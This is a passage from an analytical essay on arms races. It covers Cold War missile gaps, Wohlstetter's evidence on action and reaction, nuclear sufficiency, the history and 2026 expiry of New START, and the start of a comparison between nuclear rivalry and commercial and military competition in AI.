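He thinks Europe before 1914 came close to the severe case, and he is not surprised that Richardson's theory fits those years well. Yet leaders expected a quick war that the attacker would win, and trenches and machine guns instead gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. States respond to the danger they believe they are in, so a false belief that attackers have the advantage can drive an arms race.

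States also differ in how much a mistake would harm them. A country that could survive a surprise attack or a broken treaty can wait for clear evidence before it responds, but one that could not has to act on the first ambiguous sign.

Some states have felt safe with unequal forces. In 1922 Japan agreed to a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan's fleet was too small to win a battle far from home, and the American fleet had no well-protected bases from which to attack Japan. The arrangement suited both countries as long as each mainly wanted to keep what it had, which was no longer true of Japan by 1941.

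### The bomber gap and the missile gap

American planners in the 1950s twice feared that they had fallen behind when they were well ahead.

In 1955 the Soviet air force showed off a new long-range bomber at an air display near Moscow. American intelligence came to expect several hundred of them by about 1960. From 1956, U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet airfields, and the pictures showed far fewer. The Soviet Union ended up with at most about 200 heavy bombers. Meanwhile, the United States had stepped up production of its B-52 bomber, eventually building 744.

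The fear then moved to intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can reach one superpower from the other. Many American experts thought the Soviet Union had a lead big enough for blackmail or even a successful first strike. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* contrasts this belief with the intelligence estimate of 1961, by which time American satellites were photographing Soviet territory. The Soviet Union had four ICBMs, all at one site and without hardened silos, while the United States had about forty. The American army and navy had doubted the Soviet lead, but their dissent had little influence.

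By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. Fear of a missile gap had helped to start the programmes, but it can't fully explain the size of the force, because American officials settled on the final size after they knew that the gap was imaginary. By then the programmes had money, factories and supporters.

The belief that a rival was building the weapon had been wrong before. Many of the scientists who pressed for the Manhattan Project believed they were racing Nazi Germany, but Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. The Bulletin argues that the scientists were right to go ahead given what they knew, but that better intelligence might have delayed the bomb in both America and the Soviet Union, whose spies stole American secrets.

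The gaps are weaker evidence against matching than they first appear. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, exaggerated his missile programme, so the Americans were partly reacting to what he wanted them to believe. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, adds that intelligence underestimated the number of shorter-range Soviet missiles aimed at Europe. By 1963 the Soviet Union had enough extra missiles of this kind to roughly offset the ICBMs it had been expected to build but hadn't, which were the missiles Americans feared most.

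### Did the superpowers really react to each other?

By the early 1970s, many critics of American policy had generalised from the missile gap. They thought the Pentagon always overestimated the Soviet threat and then overreacted to its own estimate, forcing Moscow to respond. Wohlstetter tested the claim that the Pentagon always overestimated. He collected 51 long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that American defence secretaries made between 1962 and 1971, and compared them with what the Soviet Union deployed.

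Each prediction had a low and a high figure. The midpoint was too high in only 2 of the 51 cases, and even the high figure was too low in 42. For ICBMs, the average midpoint was 67% of the true number. These totals include missiles that the Soviet Union already had or was visibly building. If those are excluded, the actual increase in ICBMs was about three times what the secretaries predicted.

Wohlstetter also denied that overestimates must lead to overreaction. Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, argued against a large missile defence for American cities because he expected the Soviet missile force to grow and overwhelm it. Underestimates can also encourage spending. In the early 1950s, the United States began an expensive system of air defences partly because its planners didn't expect to face ICBMs until the late 1960s.

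Budgets also limit a spiral. Wohlstetter mocked a 1958 study that imagined the Soviet Union building 50,000 missiles to destroy Western launchers and the West building half a million in reply. At the going price, that reply would have cost more than America's entire national income. Actual American spending on strategic forces fell steeply after 1961. In *Rivals, But No "Race"*, the second part of his article, Wohlstetter (1974) argued that the word "race" makes no sense unless a racing side is at least increasing its forces or budgets.

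The Americans had let their number of missiles level off, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would do the same, but the Soviet Union kept building and overtook them. Harold Brown, US defence secretary in the late 1970s, summed up the experience: "When we build, they build. When we cut, they build."

*A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023), an article for War on the Rocks, quotes Brown's remark and cites two formerly secret studies. A 1973 study by the research institute RAND found that Soviet and American responses to each other were slow and too varied for any general theory. A Pentagon history completed in 1981 found that the two sides neither imitated each other nor responded quickly.

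Costlow and colleagues point to politics inside the Soviet Union, rather than American actions, to explain the Soviet build-up. Interviews with former Soviet officials after the Cold War suggested that the main cause was the Military Industrial Commission, which ran weapons procurement. It wanted to keep design bureaus and factories busy, and political leaders were too weak to stop it. Soviet ideas about war also mattered. Moscow invested in air defences and huge land-based missiles because it wanted to be able to fight and survive a nuclear war, while the United States relied on smaller missiles and cut its defences.

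Costlow and colleagues use this history to argue that fear of an arms race shouldn't stop the United States from expanding its arsenal today. Their policy aim doesn't make their history wrong, but there are several good replies to that history.

The best-known description of this matching came in 1975 from Paul C. Warnke, a former Pentagon official, who compared the superpowers to apes on a treadmill, as his grandson recounts in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019). When the Soviet Union moved towards missile defences in the mid-1960s, the United States developed its own and put several warheads on each missile to get past the Soviet defences. The Soviet Union then began to put several warheads on its missiles too. This is a clear case of action and reaction, but a count of missiles would not show it, because the response was to add warheads to existing missiles.

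Brown's remark also doesn't by itself refute Richardson's model, in which a country that starts far behind will build whether its rival builds or cuts. In the worked example, if A has 10 units of arms and B has only 2, B builds at a rate of 16. If A cuts to 8, B still builds at a rate of 14. The Soviet Union was very far behind in the early 1960s, so some of what Wohlstetter measured was probably a delayed reaction to the earlier American build-up. A delayed reaction doesn't explain why the Soviet Union kept building after it caught up, so Costlow and colleagues are probably right that domestic causes drove much of the Soviet building by the 1970s.

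Wohlstetter's test covers only how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, which Americans underestimated. They later overestimated what those missiles could do. In the late 1970s, many Americans feared that accurate Soviet missiles could destroy American missiles in a first strike. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) uses Soviet archives to show that American intelligence had substantially overestimated both the accuracy of the Soviet missiles and the strength of their silos. The Soviet force couldn't have carried out a successful first strike, and Podvig finds no sign that Moscow ever tried to acquire one that could.

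Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, takes a sensible middle position. He agrees with Wohlstetter that the phrase "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but notes that each superpower treated the other as its main enemy and watched the other's weapons programmes closely. The evidence rules out a tight spiral in which each side matches every new weapon the other builds, but it is consistent with slow, lopsided reactions mixed with domestic pressures.

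The loose link between the two build-ups weakens the case for unilateral restraint as well as the case for matching. Warnke wanted the United States to suspend many of its new weapons programmes and to continue the suspension only if Moscow froze its own build-up. If Soviet production depended little on what the United States built, Moscow was unlikely to reciprocate quickly, though the two governments did trade unilateral cuts in 1991. But if the superpowers could go for years without matching each other and neither attacked, matching was less necessary than planners claimed.

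### How much is enough

An alternative to matching is sufficiency, the view that a state needs only enough weapons to be sure of retaliating. In 1957 analysts working for the US Navy tried to work out how much was enough, and estimated that destroying enemy cities would take at most 1,000 megatons, whereas destroying enemy nuclear forces would take at least 10,000. The number of large cities hardly changes, but the analysts' follow-up study in 1960 concluded that the requirement for attacking forces had practically no limit, because it would grow whenever the enemy's arsenal did.

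Wohlstetter thought it bizarre to avoid an arms race by aiming only at civilians, and pointed out that nobody had ever proposed that armies should aim at villages instead of each other. He also suspected that the analysts favored targeting cities because early missiles were too inaccurate to hit much else. But he did not dispute the arithmetic of a fixed target list.

McNamara made the idea official policy in the 1960s under the name "assured destruction". By the end of his time in office, he required that the United States be able to absorb a Soviet attack and then destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The Pentagon calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30% of the population and destroy 76% of industry. Doubling the number to 800 would raise these figures to only 39% and 77%, because the first 400 would already have hit the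 biggest cities. The requirement served mainly as a way to resist requests for more missiles. In practice, American war plans always also included Soviet military targets.

Nothing in McNamara's criteria refers to how many warheads the Soviet Union has. It comes in indirectly, because the 400 warheads have to survive an attack and get through any defences. If D is the number that must arrive, s is the share that survives and p is the share of those that gets through, a country needs

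N = D / (s × p).

If D is 400, half the force would survive an attack and there are no defences, the country needs 800 warheads. The enemy can double its arsenal without changing that number, provided the extra warheads can't destroy any more of the country's force. But if only a tenth of the force would survive, the country needs 4,000.

It is usually cheaper to protect weapons than to buy more of them, and Jervis thought submarines protected them best. Missiles in silos can attack other missiles in silos, so each side has to worry about how many the other has. Submarine missiles can't find enemy submarines, so if both sides rely on submarines, each can ignore the size of the other's force. Jervis also assumed submarine missiles were too inaccurate to threaten silos. They no longer are, so his argument now works only for countries that keep enough of their retaliatory force at sea or otherwise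 hidden.

China is the main example of a nuclear power that declined to match its rivals' arsenals. It tested its first bomb in 1964, and for decades it kept a few hundred warheads at most while the superpowers had tens of thousands. In Richardson's terms, its reaction coefficient was close to zero. Costlow and colleagues reasonably treat China's case as powerful evidence against the action-reaction theory.

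China's example is less conclusive about whether a small arsenal is enough. Nobody attacked China with nuclear weapons, but that may have had little to do with its arsenal. China was poor for much of the period and might have built more weapons if it could have afforded them. Its missiles were also vulnerable, so it relied on its enemies' fear that one or two might survive an attack.

### When enough stops being enough

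Sufficiency depends on secure retaliation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy describe three threats to retaliation, which correspond to hurdles on Wohlstetter's list: a first strike that destroys all the weapons, an attack on the communications that leaders need to order a response, and missile defences that can stop whatever survives.

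Extra warheads do little to make up for broken communications, since surviving missiles are useless if nobody can order their launch. They do help against missile defences, which is why defences can restart a build-up. If defences stop half of the incoming warheads, a country that needed 800 now needs 1,600. An enemy's ability to strike first with accuracy has the same effect, because fewer warheads would survive to be launched. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised the problem with defences, and in 1972 they agreed to keep theirs very small.

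A country may also want its weapons to protect its allies, and then having weapons that can survive a first strike may not be enough. It is easier to believe that the United States would retaliate for the destruction of New York than for an invasion of West Germany, when it knew that the Soviet Union would respond by destroying New York. One way to make the promise to an ally more believable is to have enough warheads to destroy most of the enemy's missiles first, and that number depends on how many missiles the enemy has. China had no such promises to keep, so it could more easily accept having a small arsenal.

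Jervis discusses two more reasons people gave for matching even when retaliation was secure. A nuclear war might begin with a few limited strikes, and the side with more missiles could keep trading them for longer. Allies and neutral countries might also take a smaller arsenal as a sign of weakness. Jervis replies that both worries depended on beliefs that Washington could influence. Other countries took their ideas about the nuclear balance largely from American debates, so if American officials consistently said extra missiles were a waste of money, a Soviet lead would impress few people. Moscow would hardly risk a limited strike if the Americans insisted that any nuclear war would get out of control.

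This argument is persuasive about neutral countries but less so about allies. A West German government that relied on American protection had good reason to ask whether the United States would risk its own cities to defend West Germany, and a speech about wasted money would not have reassured it.

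## Why the numbers fell and the rivalry returned

Between 1967 and 2023 the United States cut its nuclear stockpile by about 27,500 warheads. The dates of the cuts and the kinds of weapons removed point mostly to causes other than the one the hopeful reading assumes, which is that each weapon had become more powerful.

### When the warheads went

The government counts given earlier show how much of the fall came in each period.

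| Period | Fall in US stockpile | Share of the whole fall | Treaty limits in force on offensive weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–1986 | 7,938 | 29% | Limits on launchers from 1972 |
| 1986–1989 | 1,100 | 4% | INF Treaty from 1988 |
| 1989–1993 | 10,706 | 39% | INF Treaty |
| 1993–2023 | 7,763 | 28% | START I, SORT, New START |

More than 70% of the cuts came before any treaty in force capped the number of long-range warheads, and no treaty has ever capped the whole stockpile.

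During the first period, the Cold War continued and the Soviet stockpile grew. The Americans were mainly getting rid of weapons that had lost their purpose. For example, they had built thousands of nuclear warheads to shoot down Soviet bombers, and these became much less useful once missiles became the main threat. Better weapons may have played some part, since one reliable missile can replace several bombs that might never arrive. But the number of American warheads that could reach the Soviet Union rose during these years, so Washington had hardly decided it had enough.

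Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Many of these missiles were new and very capable. From West Germany, the American Pershing II could have hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes, and Moscow badly wanted it gone. Better weapons therefore helped bring about the treaty by frightening the other side, rather than by leading a government to decide that it could manage with fewer weapons because each one was better. The treaty let both countries keep the nuclear explosives from the missiles, so it did little to reduce the number of warheads.

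The fastest cuts began in September 1991. President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, and take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, and both countries made these cuts without a treaty or inspectors.

The reasons for the cuts were political and had nothing to do with weapons becoming more powerful. NATO had kept nuclear shells in West Germany to stop an invading army. By 1991 Germany had reunited and the Soviet alliance in eastern Europe had dissolved, so the shells would have landed on countries that were no longer enemies. Hardliners in Moscow had also attempted a coup that August, and American officials worried about who would control the thousands of small warheads scattered across a disintegrating Soviet Union.

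The two governments signed START I, the first treaty to cut their long-range arsenals, in July 1991, but it didn't take effect until December 1994. By then the number of American warheads had already fallen by about half since 1989. Officials may have made some cuts early because they knew the treaty was coming, but START I didn't cover short-range weapons.

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left more than 3,000 long-range warheads in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. All three countries agreed to give them up, and the last ones reached Russia in 1996. Russia could no longer afford the Soviet arsenal. Its economy shrank by about 40% during the 1990s, and the United States paid to cut up some of Russia's submarines and missiles. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put Russia's stockpile at perhaps 4,400 warheads, about 88% below the Soviet total of roughly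 37,000 in 1986.

Cost is a weaker explanation for the American cuts, because the arsenal had already been expensive for forty years without being halved. The new factor was the disappearance of the enemy that had justified the expense.

Political decisions also led to deeper cuts than treaties required in the 2000s. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) of 2002 capped deployed long-range warheads at 2,200 but set no limit on warheads in storage. It also provided for fewer checks than START I (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms*, 2026). The United States still cut its total stockpile from about 10,000 warheads in 2003 to about 5,100 in 2009, because George W. Bush's administration had decided it didn't need so many.

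Political change therefore explains the size and speed of the cuts better than treaty design does, and the power of individual weapons explains very little. Better aim probably made planners more willing to give up spare warheads, but a gradual improvement in guidance can't explain halving an arsenal in four years.

Treaties made some of the cuts harder to reverse. Under START I, the two sides blew up missile silos and cut up bombers, leaving the pieces where the other side's satellites could see them. But treaties needed political goodwill too. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US Senate refused to ratify SALT II, an earlier agreement to limit long-range missiles and bombers, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979.

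### The gap in SALT I

SALT I, the first agreement to limit long-range missiles, froze the number of launchers on each side in 1972. A launcher is a silo or submarine tube that can fire one missile. Each side could use satellites to count the other's silos and submarines, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone, and the agreement didn't limit warheads.

Both countries were learning to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. These warheads are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. The United States had 1,710 launchers for long-range missiles, which could threaten one target each if every missile carried a single warhead. By 1978 the Americans had put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles, so the same launchers could threaten about 7,300 targets.

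The United States started deploying MIRVs in 1970, before SALT I, and the Soviet Union would probably have followed whatever the agreement contained. SALT I therefore didn't cause their spread, but its freeze on launchers made adding warheads the obvious way to expand an arsenal.

MIRVs also made striking first more tempting. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses two missiles to destroy one. If every missile carries ten, one missile can attack five silos and destroy 50 warheads. An attacker willing to risk using only one warhead per silo could threaten ten silos with one missile. Kristensen and Korda explain that leaders who fear such an attack may feel pressure to launch their missiles before losing them. For decades, Russia and the United States have given this as their reason for keeping missiles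 on high alert.

START II would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. The United States and Russia signed it in 1993, but it never took effect, and Russia withdrew from it in 2002 after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences. The United States later cut its land-based missiles to one warhead each anyway, while Russia kept multiple warheads on some of its own.

A state doesn't always expand its arsenal when treaties leave it free to, because it also needs a reason. China could have deployed MIRVs from the early 1980s but waited until 2014, and it still doesn't seem to have put them on the missiles in its new silos. No treaty limits Russia's short-range nuclear weapons either. The United States predicted in 2020 that Russia would greatly increase their number, but *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (Stockholm International Peace Research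 Institute, 2026) reports that this still hasn't happened.

### New START and the warheads in storage

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited warheads as well as launchers. Each country could have at most:

- 1,550 deployed long-range warheads;
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers;
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers in total, including those not in use.

The third limit was meant to stop either country from keeping many empty launchers that it could load quickly. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many bombs and cruise missiles it could carry. This is one reason estimates of the deployed American arsenal, at about 1,700 warheads, are higher than the cap.

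The treaty also let each side monitor the other's forces closely. They traded data regularly, promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), negotiators even agreed inspectors could bring flashlights and two rolls of adhesive tape. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never restarted. In early 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine, and both sides stopped exchanging data.

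Even so, the caps mostly held. The US State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, although it thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead cap for parts of 2024. Neither country seems to have been trying hard to expand its arsenal.

The United States and Russia could both deploy more warheads without building any new ones, because they kept thousands in reserve. Moving these from storage onto missiles and bombers is called uploading. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many warheads the United States could add this way.

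| American force | Possible extra warheads | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Days or weeks for the hundreds stored at bomber bases |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 realistically, 800–900 at most | Many months |
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | Slower than submarines |

American bombers have carried no nuclear weapons on alert since 1992, which makes them the easiest force to reload. Submarines would have to return to port one after another to take on more warheads. Each of their missiles carries four or five warheads and has room for eight, but with every missile full, a crew could not fire just a few warheads if the president ordered it. About half of the 400 land-based missiles could carry three warheads instead of one.

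Russia could add roughly 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines and hundreds to its bombers. If Russia and the United States both loaded as many warheads as they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double. The Federation of American Scientists considers this very unlikely and thinks smaller increases are more plausible.

A reserve is partly insurance. If engineers find a fault in one type of warhead, the country can replace it with another type. But a rival can't easily tell insurance from preparation for a build-up, which creates a security dilemma. The cuts in deployed weapons were real, but nothing in New START made them hard to undo.

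### The treaty runs out

Vladimir Putin proposed in September 2025 that Russia and the United States observe New START's central limits for a year after it expired, without any verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but in January he told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires", a remark quoted by the Quincy Institute. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the United States still hadn't formally answered Putin's offer when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called that day for a new and better treaty instead.

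American officials complained that the old treaty left out China and short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has about 2,000 and the United States about 200. Both complaints are fair, but they seem weak reasons to reject Putin's offer, since the two countries could have kept to the caps while negotiating about everything else. The better objection is that the offer included no way to check compliance. Experts consulted for Chatham House's *The US and Russia* saw a one-year moratorium as a sign of goodwill that couldn't sustain arms control by itself.

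Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. The United States made no equivalent promise. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, pointed out that the United States could deploy warheads it had in storage if the president ordered it. China refused to join negotiations, arguing that the two countries with by far the largest arsenals should make cuts first.

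Governments also find it harder than they once did to keep arms control separate from their other quarrels. Washington and Moscow often managed this during the Cold War because they thought nuclear weapons were too dangerous to tie to ordinary disputes. Russia now says it won't discuss nuclear limits without a broader improvement in relations. China suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions.

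In October 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the lack of a treaty extremely dangerous and urged new talks, as Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026) reports. He also wanted any talks to take account of British and French weapons. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But they gave no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals.

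Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on the same sentence about nuclear war 41 years earlier, almost to the week (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026). Their 1985 statement came shortly before the INF Treaty and the largest cuts in history. This time there was no sign of anything similar. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball notes that in December the United States was still not negotiating with Russia or China, together or separately. He would like the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to start by freezing the size of their forces.

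### Arsenals are growing again

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The total was still falling, but only because Russia and the United States were dismantling retired warheads. Military stockpiles, which exclude retired warheads, held 9,745, about 130 more than a year before. An estimated 4,012 of those were deployed, an increase of around 100.

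A large part of both increases comes from a reassessment of Russia's forces, based partly on new information, so some of the added warheads may have existed all along. The trend is better established than the figure for any one year. Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly, and other countries are adding new ones, so SIPRI expects the worldwide total to start rising in the coming years.

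China accounts for much of the expected growth. Chatham House (2026) reports that China's arsenal roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025, and Kristensen and Korda put it at about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600. China has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, though many of its new silos may be empty. It stores most of its warheads away from its missiles and may have deployed no more than 34.

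The future size of China's arsenal is very uncertain. It would reach about 2,200 warheads by 2035 if it kept doubling every five years, but 800 if it kept adding 20 a year. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions possible parity with the United States by 2035. That is conceivable for deployed warheads, but matching the whole American stockpile of about 3,700 would require extraordinary growth. Even 1,000 warheads by 2030 would be about a quarter of the Russian or American stockpile.

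China's reasons seem to be mainly defensive. It is developing an early-warning system and a force that could launch before an attack arrived, and Kristensen and Korda think it is deploying warheads to strengthen its ability to retaliate. The growing accuracy of American missiles and the development of missile defences give it good reason to do this. The Trump administration plans a missile defence system called Golden Dome, which could cost an estimated $1.2 trillion, according to SIPRI. The National Defense University's *Strategic Assessment 2025* warns that merely pursuing it could threaten the secure retaliatory forces that China and Russia want, and lead to a destabilising arms race unless the three countries agree on limits.

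Some Americans want to respond by uploading. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, argues for a modest increase because China's growing force gives the United States more targets to cover. China has built about 320 silos in three large fields. Assigning two warheads to each silo would take 640, about 40% of the number New START allowed the United States to deploy. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, doesn't understand how anyone can believe Russia and China wouldn't respond with increases of their own, which would leave the United States with the same problem.

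Long's case depends on counterforce, whose requirements grow with every silo China builds. Kimball sees no need for more warheads. In the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026), he describes the present force as more than enough to deter any adversary. He seems right about deterring an attack on the United States itself, but it is harder to say whether the force is enough to reassure allies.

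Starting a contest over uploading warheads is also dangerous. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, told the Senate that Russia could quickly pull ahead if the United States began to expand first.

For now, both countries are struggling to replace the weapons they have. America's new land-based missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81% over its original budget. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late, and most of its test launches have failed. Russian factories also have to supply the war in Ukraine. Michael Elliott, who represented the American military at the New START talks, thinks the Pentagon will be reluctant to let uploading compete with its replacement programmes. These problems may slow the arms race, which no treaty now restrains.

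The INF Treaty has also ended. The United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. In 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine with conventional warheads. The missile can carry at least six re-entry vehicles and can also be armed with nuclear warheads. Russia appears to have since deployed it in Belarus. Britain has raised the ceiling on its stockpile, and in March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in the number of French warheads.

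### What the reductions were worth

The reductions eliminated tens of thousands of weapons that could have caused an accident, fallen into the wrong hands or been used in a war. A nuclear war would still be a catastrophe today, but it could involve far fewer warheads than in 1986.

The savings are harder to measure. New START let the American military spend money elsewhere, since it didn't have to prepare for an unlimited Russian build-up. Replacing a smaller arsenal also costs less than replacing a larger one, but the United States still expects to spend about $1 trillion on its nuclear programmes over the next decade.

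Inspections may have saved money indirectly. Elliott explains that when intelligence agencies can't look closely at a rival's forces, their estimates widen and cautious commanders ask for more weapons. For example, if inspectors can establish that a rival has between 1,500 and 1,600 warheads, the range without inspectors might be 1,300 to 2,000. A commander who plans for the worst would then plan for 400 more warheads, even if the rival had added none. In *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, Albertson (2026) wants a new treaty to focus on inspections and information instead of numerical limits. The last years of New START give him some support. The caps roughly held without inspections, but the Americans could no longer be sure whether Russia was just under the warhead limit or just over it.

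The reductions didn't end the rivalry. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads, more than half of those deployed, are still on high alert, and nearly all of them belong to Russia and the United States. Both countries are replacing almost every part of their nuclear forces. Kristensen and Korda list several reasons why states modernise, including ageing weapons and corporate lobbying, but they think the most important may be that states want to be able to retaliate even as an enemy's weapons and defences improve. That motive existed during the Cold War, and cutting the number of warheads didn't remove it.

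Rendall (2026) argues in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* that governments have kept relying on nuclear weapons, which could destroy them, because the weapons became locked in. When they were new, people disagreed about whether they threatened humanity's survival. Some scientists and politicians wanted international control, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had organised their security around the bomb, and giving it up had become difficult and costly.

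Rendall's second explanation is about how the risk is spread over time. Many people think that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but would make one far worse if it came. In *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, he argues that this trade-off can look good to each generation while being terrible for all of them together. Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year. A president with a four-year term faces a risk of about 4%, and will have more urgent problems. Over a century the risk is about 63%. Surveys fit this pattern. Many Americans and Russians have thought that a nuclear war could well kill them, but few have named it as one of their country's biggest problems.

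Rendall concludes that deterrence will eventually fail if we rely on it forever. This depends on the annual risk of nuclear war staying above some minimum. If the risk started at 1% a year but halved every twenty years, the total chance of a war would never exceed about 26%. Failure is therefore not inevitable, but avoiding it requires the risk to keep falling, and the events of 2026 give little reason to think that it is.

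The opposing view is that deterrence has worked. E-International Relations' *Nuclear Non-use* quotes the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who thought that "the presence of nuclear weapons makes war less likely" because the consequences of escalation are so obvious. The United States and the Soviet Union had many crises but never fought each other directly. Earlier great powers often went to war, so this record is impressive, though exhaustion after 1945 and satisfaction with existing borders may also have helped.

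However, the long peace doesn't show that deterrence is safe. About 77 years have passed since the Soviet Union's first nuclear test. If the annual risk of nuclear war had been 5%, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been only about 2%, so the true risk was probably lower. But if the annual risk had been 1%, the chance would have been about 46%. The record is therefore compatible with a risk that Rendall would consider intolerable.

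Herzog (2026) argues in *After Nuclear Deterrence* that the stability that deterrence promises is likely to be brittle in a crisis. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 gives some support to both Herzog and Waltz. India used conventional weapons to attack Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, the kind of attack that nuclear weapons are supposed to deter. Both governments then took deliberate steps to stop the conflict from escalating, as Waltz would have expected.

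If Waltz is right that fear of retaliation kept the superpowers at peace, then the peace didn't depend on the cuts, because they were already at peace and afraid of retaliation when they owned 60,000 warheads between them.

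## What states and companies compete for in AI

A nuclear warhead is only a weapon, and its owner hopes never to use it. A frontier AI model is a product that companies sell access to. Customers use it every day for work such as writing and programming, and the revenue helps pay for the next model. Companies therefore want more customers even when they feel safe, whereas a government that feels safe can stop buying warheads.

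Economists call AI a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses throughout the economy, like steam power or electricity. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, who works on military technology at the Center for a New American Security, looks at how earlier technologies of this kind affected the balance of power. Britain and Germany industrialised early and more than doubled their output per head between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's grew by 7%. A general-purpose technology can therefore matter more than any single weapon, but its effects come slowly, as thousands of firms learn to use it.

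James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, describes AI as largely a business competition among dozens of private companies and thinks revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of success. In Richardson's equations, commercial demand would act like the grievance term, which makes a country build even if its rival has nothing. This makes the AI race less likely to ease as the nuclear one did. The fastest nuclear cuts came when the Soviet enemy was disappearing, but if the rivalry between the United States and China ended, American AI companies would still compete with each other.

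Unlike a warhead, an AI model can also help build its successor. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI programming tools already play a crucial part in AI engineering.

### Is it an arms race?

Scharre says the competition in AI is not an arms race. He uses a strict definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who counted a rivalry as an arms race only if it made military spending grow abnormally fast. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation and arms-race growth at more than 10%. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In October 2025 Scharre told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI's share was still only about 1%.

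He is right that this looks nothing like the naval race before 1914. But a small share of the budget can't rule out a race in its early stages, because Wallace's test uses growth in total military spending. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. These requests cover much less spending than the $5 billion estimate, but they grew by about 31% a year.

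Lewis and Scharre both say that AI is not a weapon, a claim that is least convincing for cyberattacks. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) describe two examples in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing them. In November 2025 Anthropic revealed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its commercial programming tool, Claude Code, to carry out 80 to 90% of a spying campaign against about 30 targets. Roughly four of the intrusions succeeded. The tool was good enough that the group didn't need a weapons programme of its own. In April 2026 Anthropic said that a new model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser.

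Scharre also worries about what he calls an arms race in speed. Since at least the 1980s, some warships have had defences that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because people would be too slow. If one side automates more of its decisions to gain speed, the other may feel forced to follow, even if it trusts people's judgement more. Automated trading has contributed to "flash crashes" in financial markets, and regulators now halt trading when prices move too fast, but nobody has the authority to halt a war. This kind of race could be dangerous even if it cost very little, so it would never show up in Wallace's test. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many AI arms races rather than one, as different countries and armed groups develop different algorithms.

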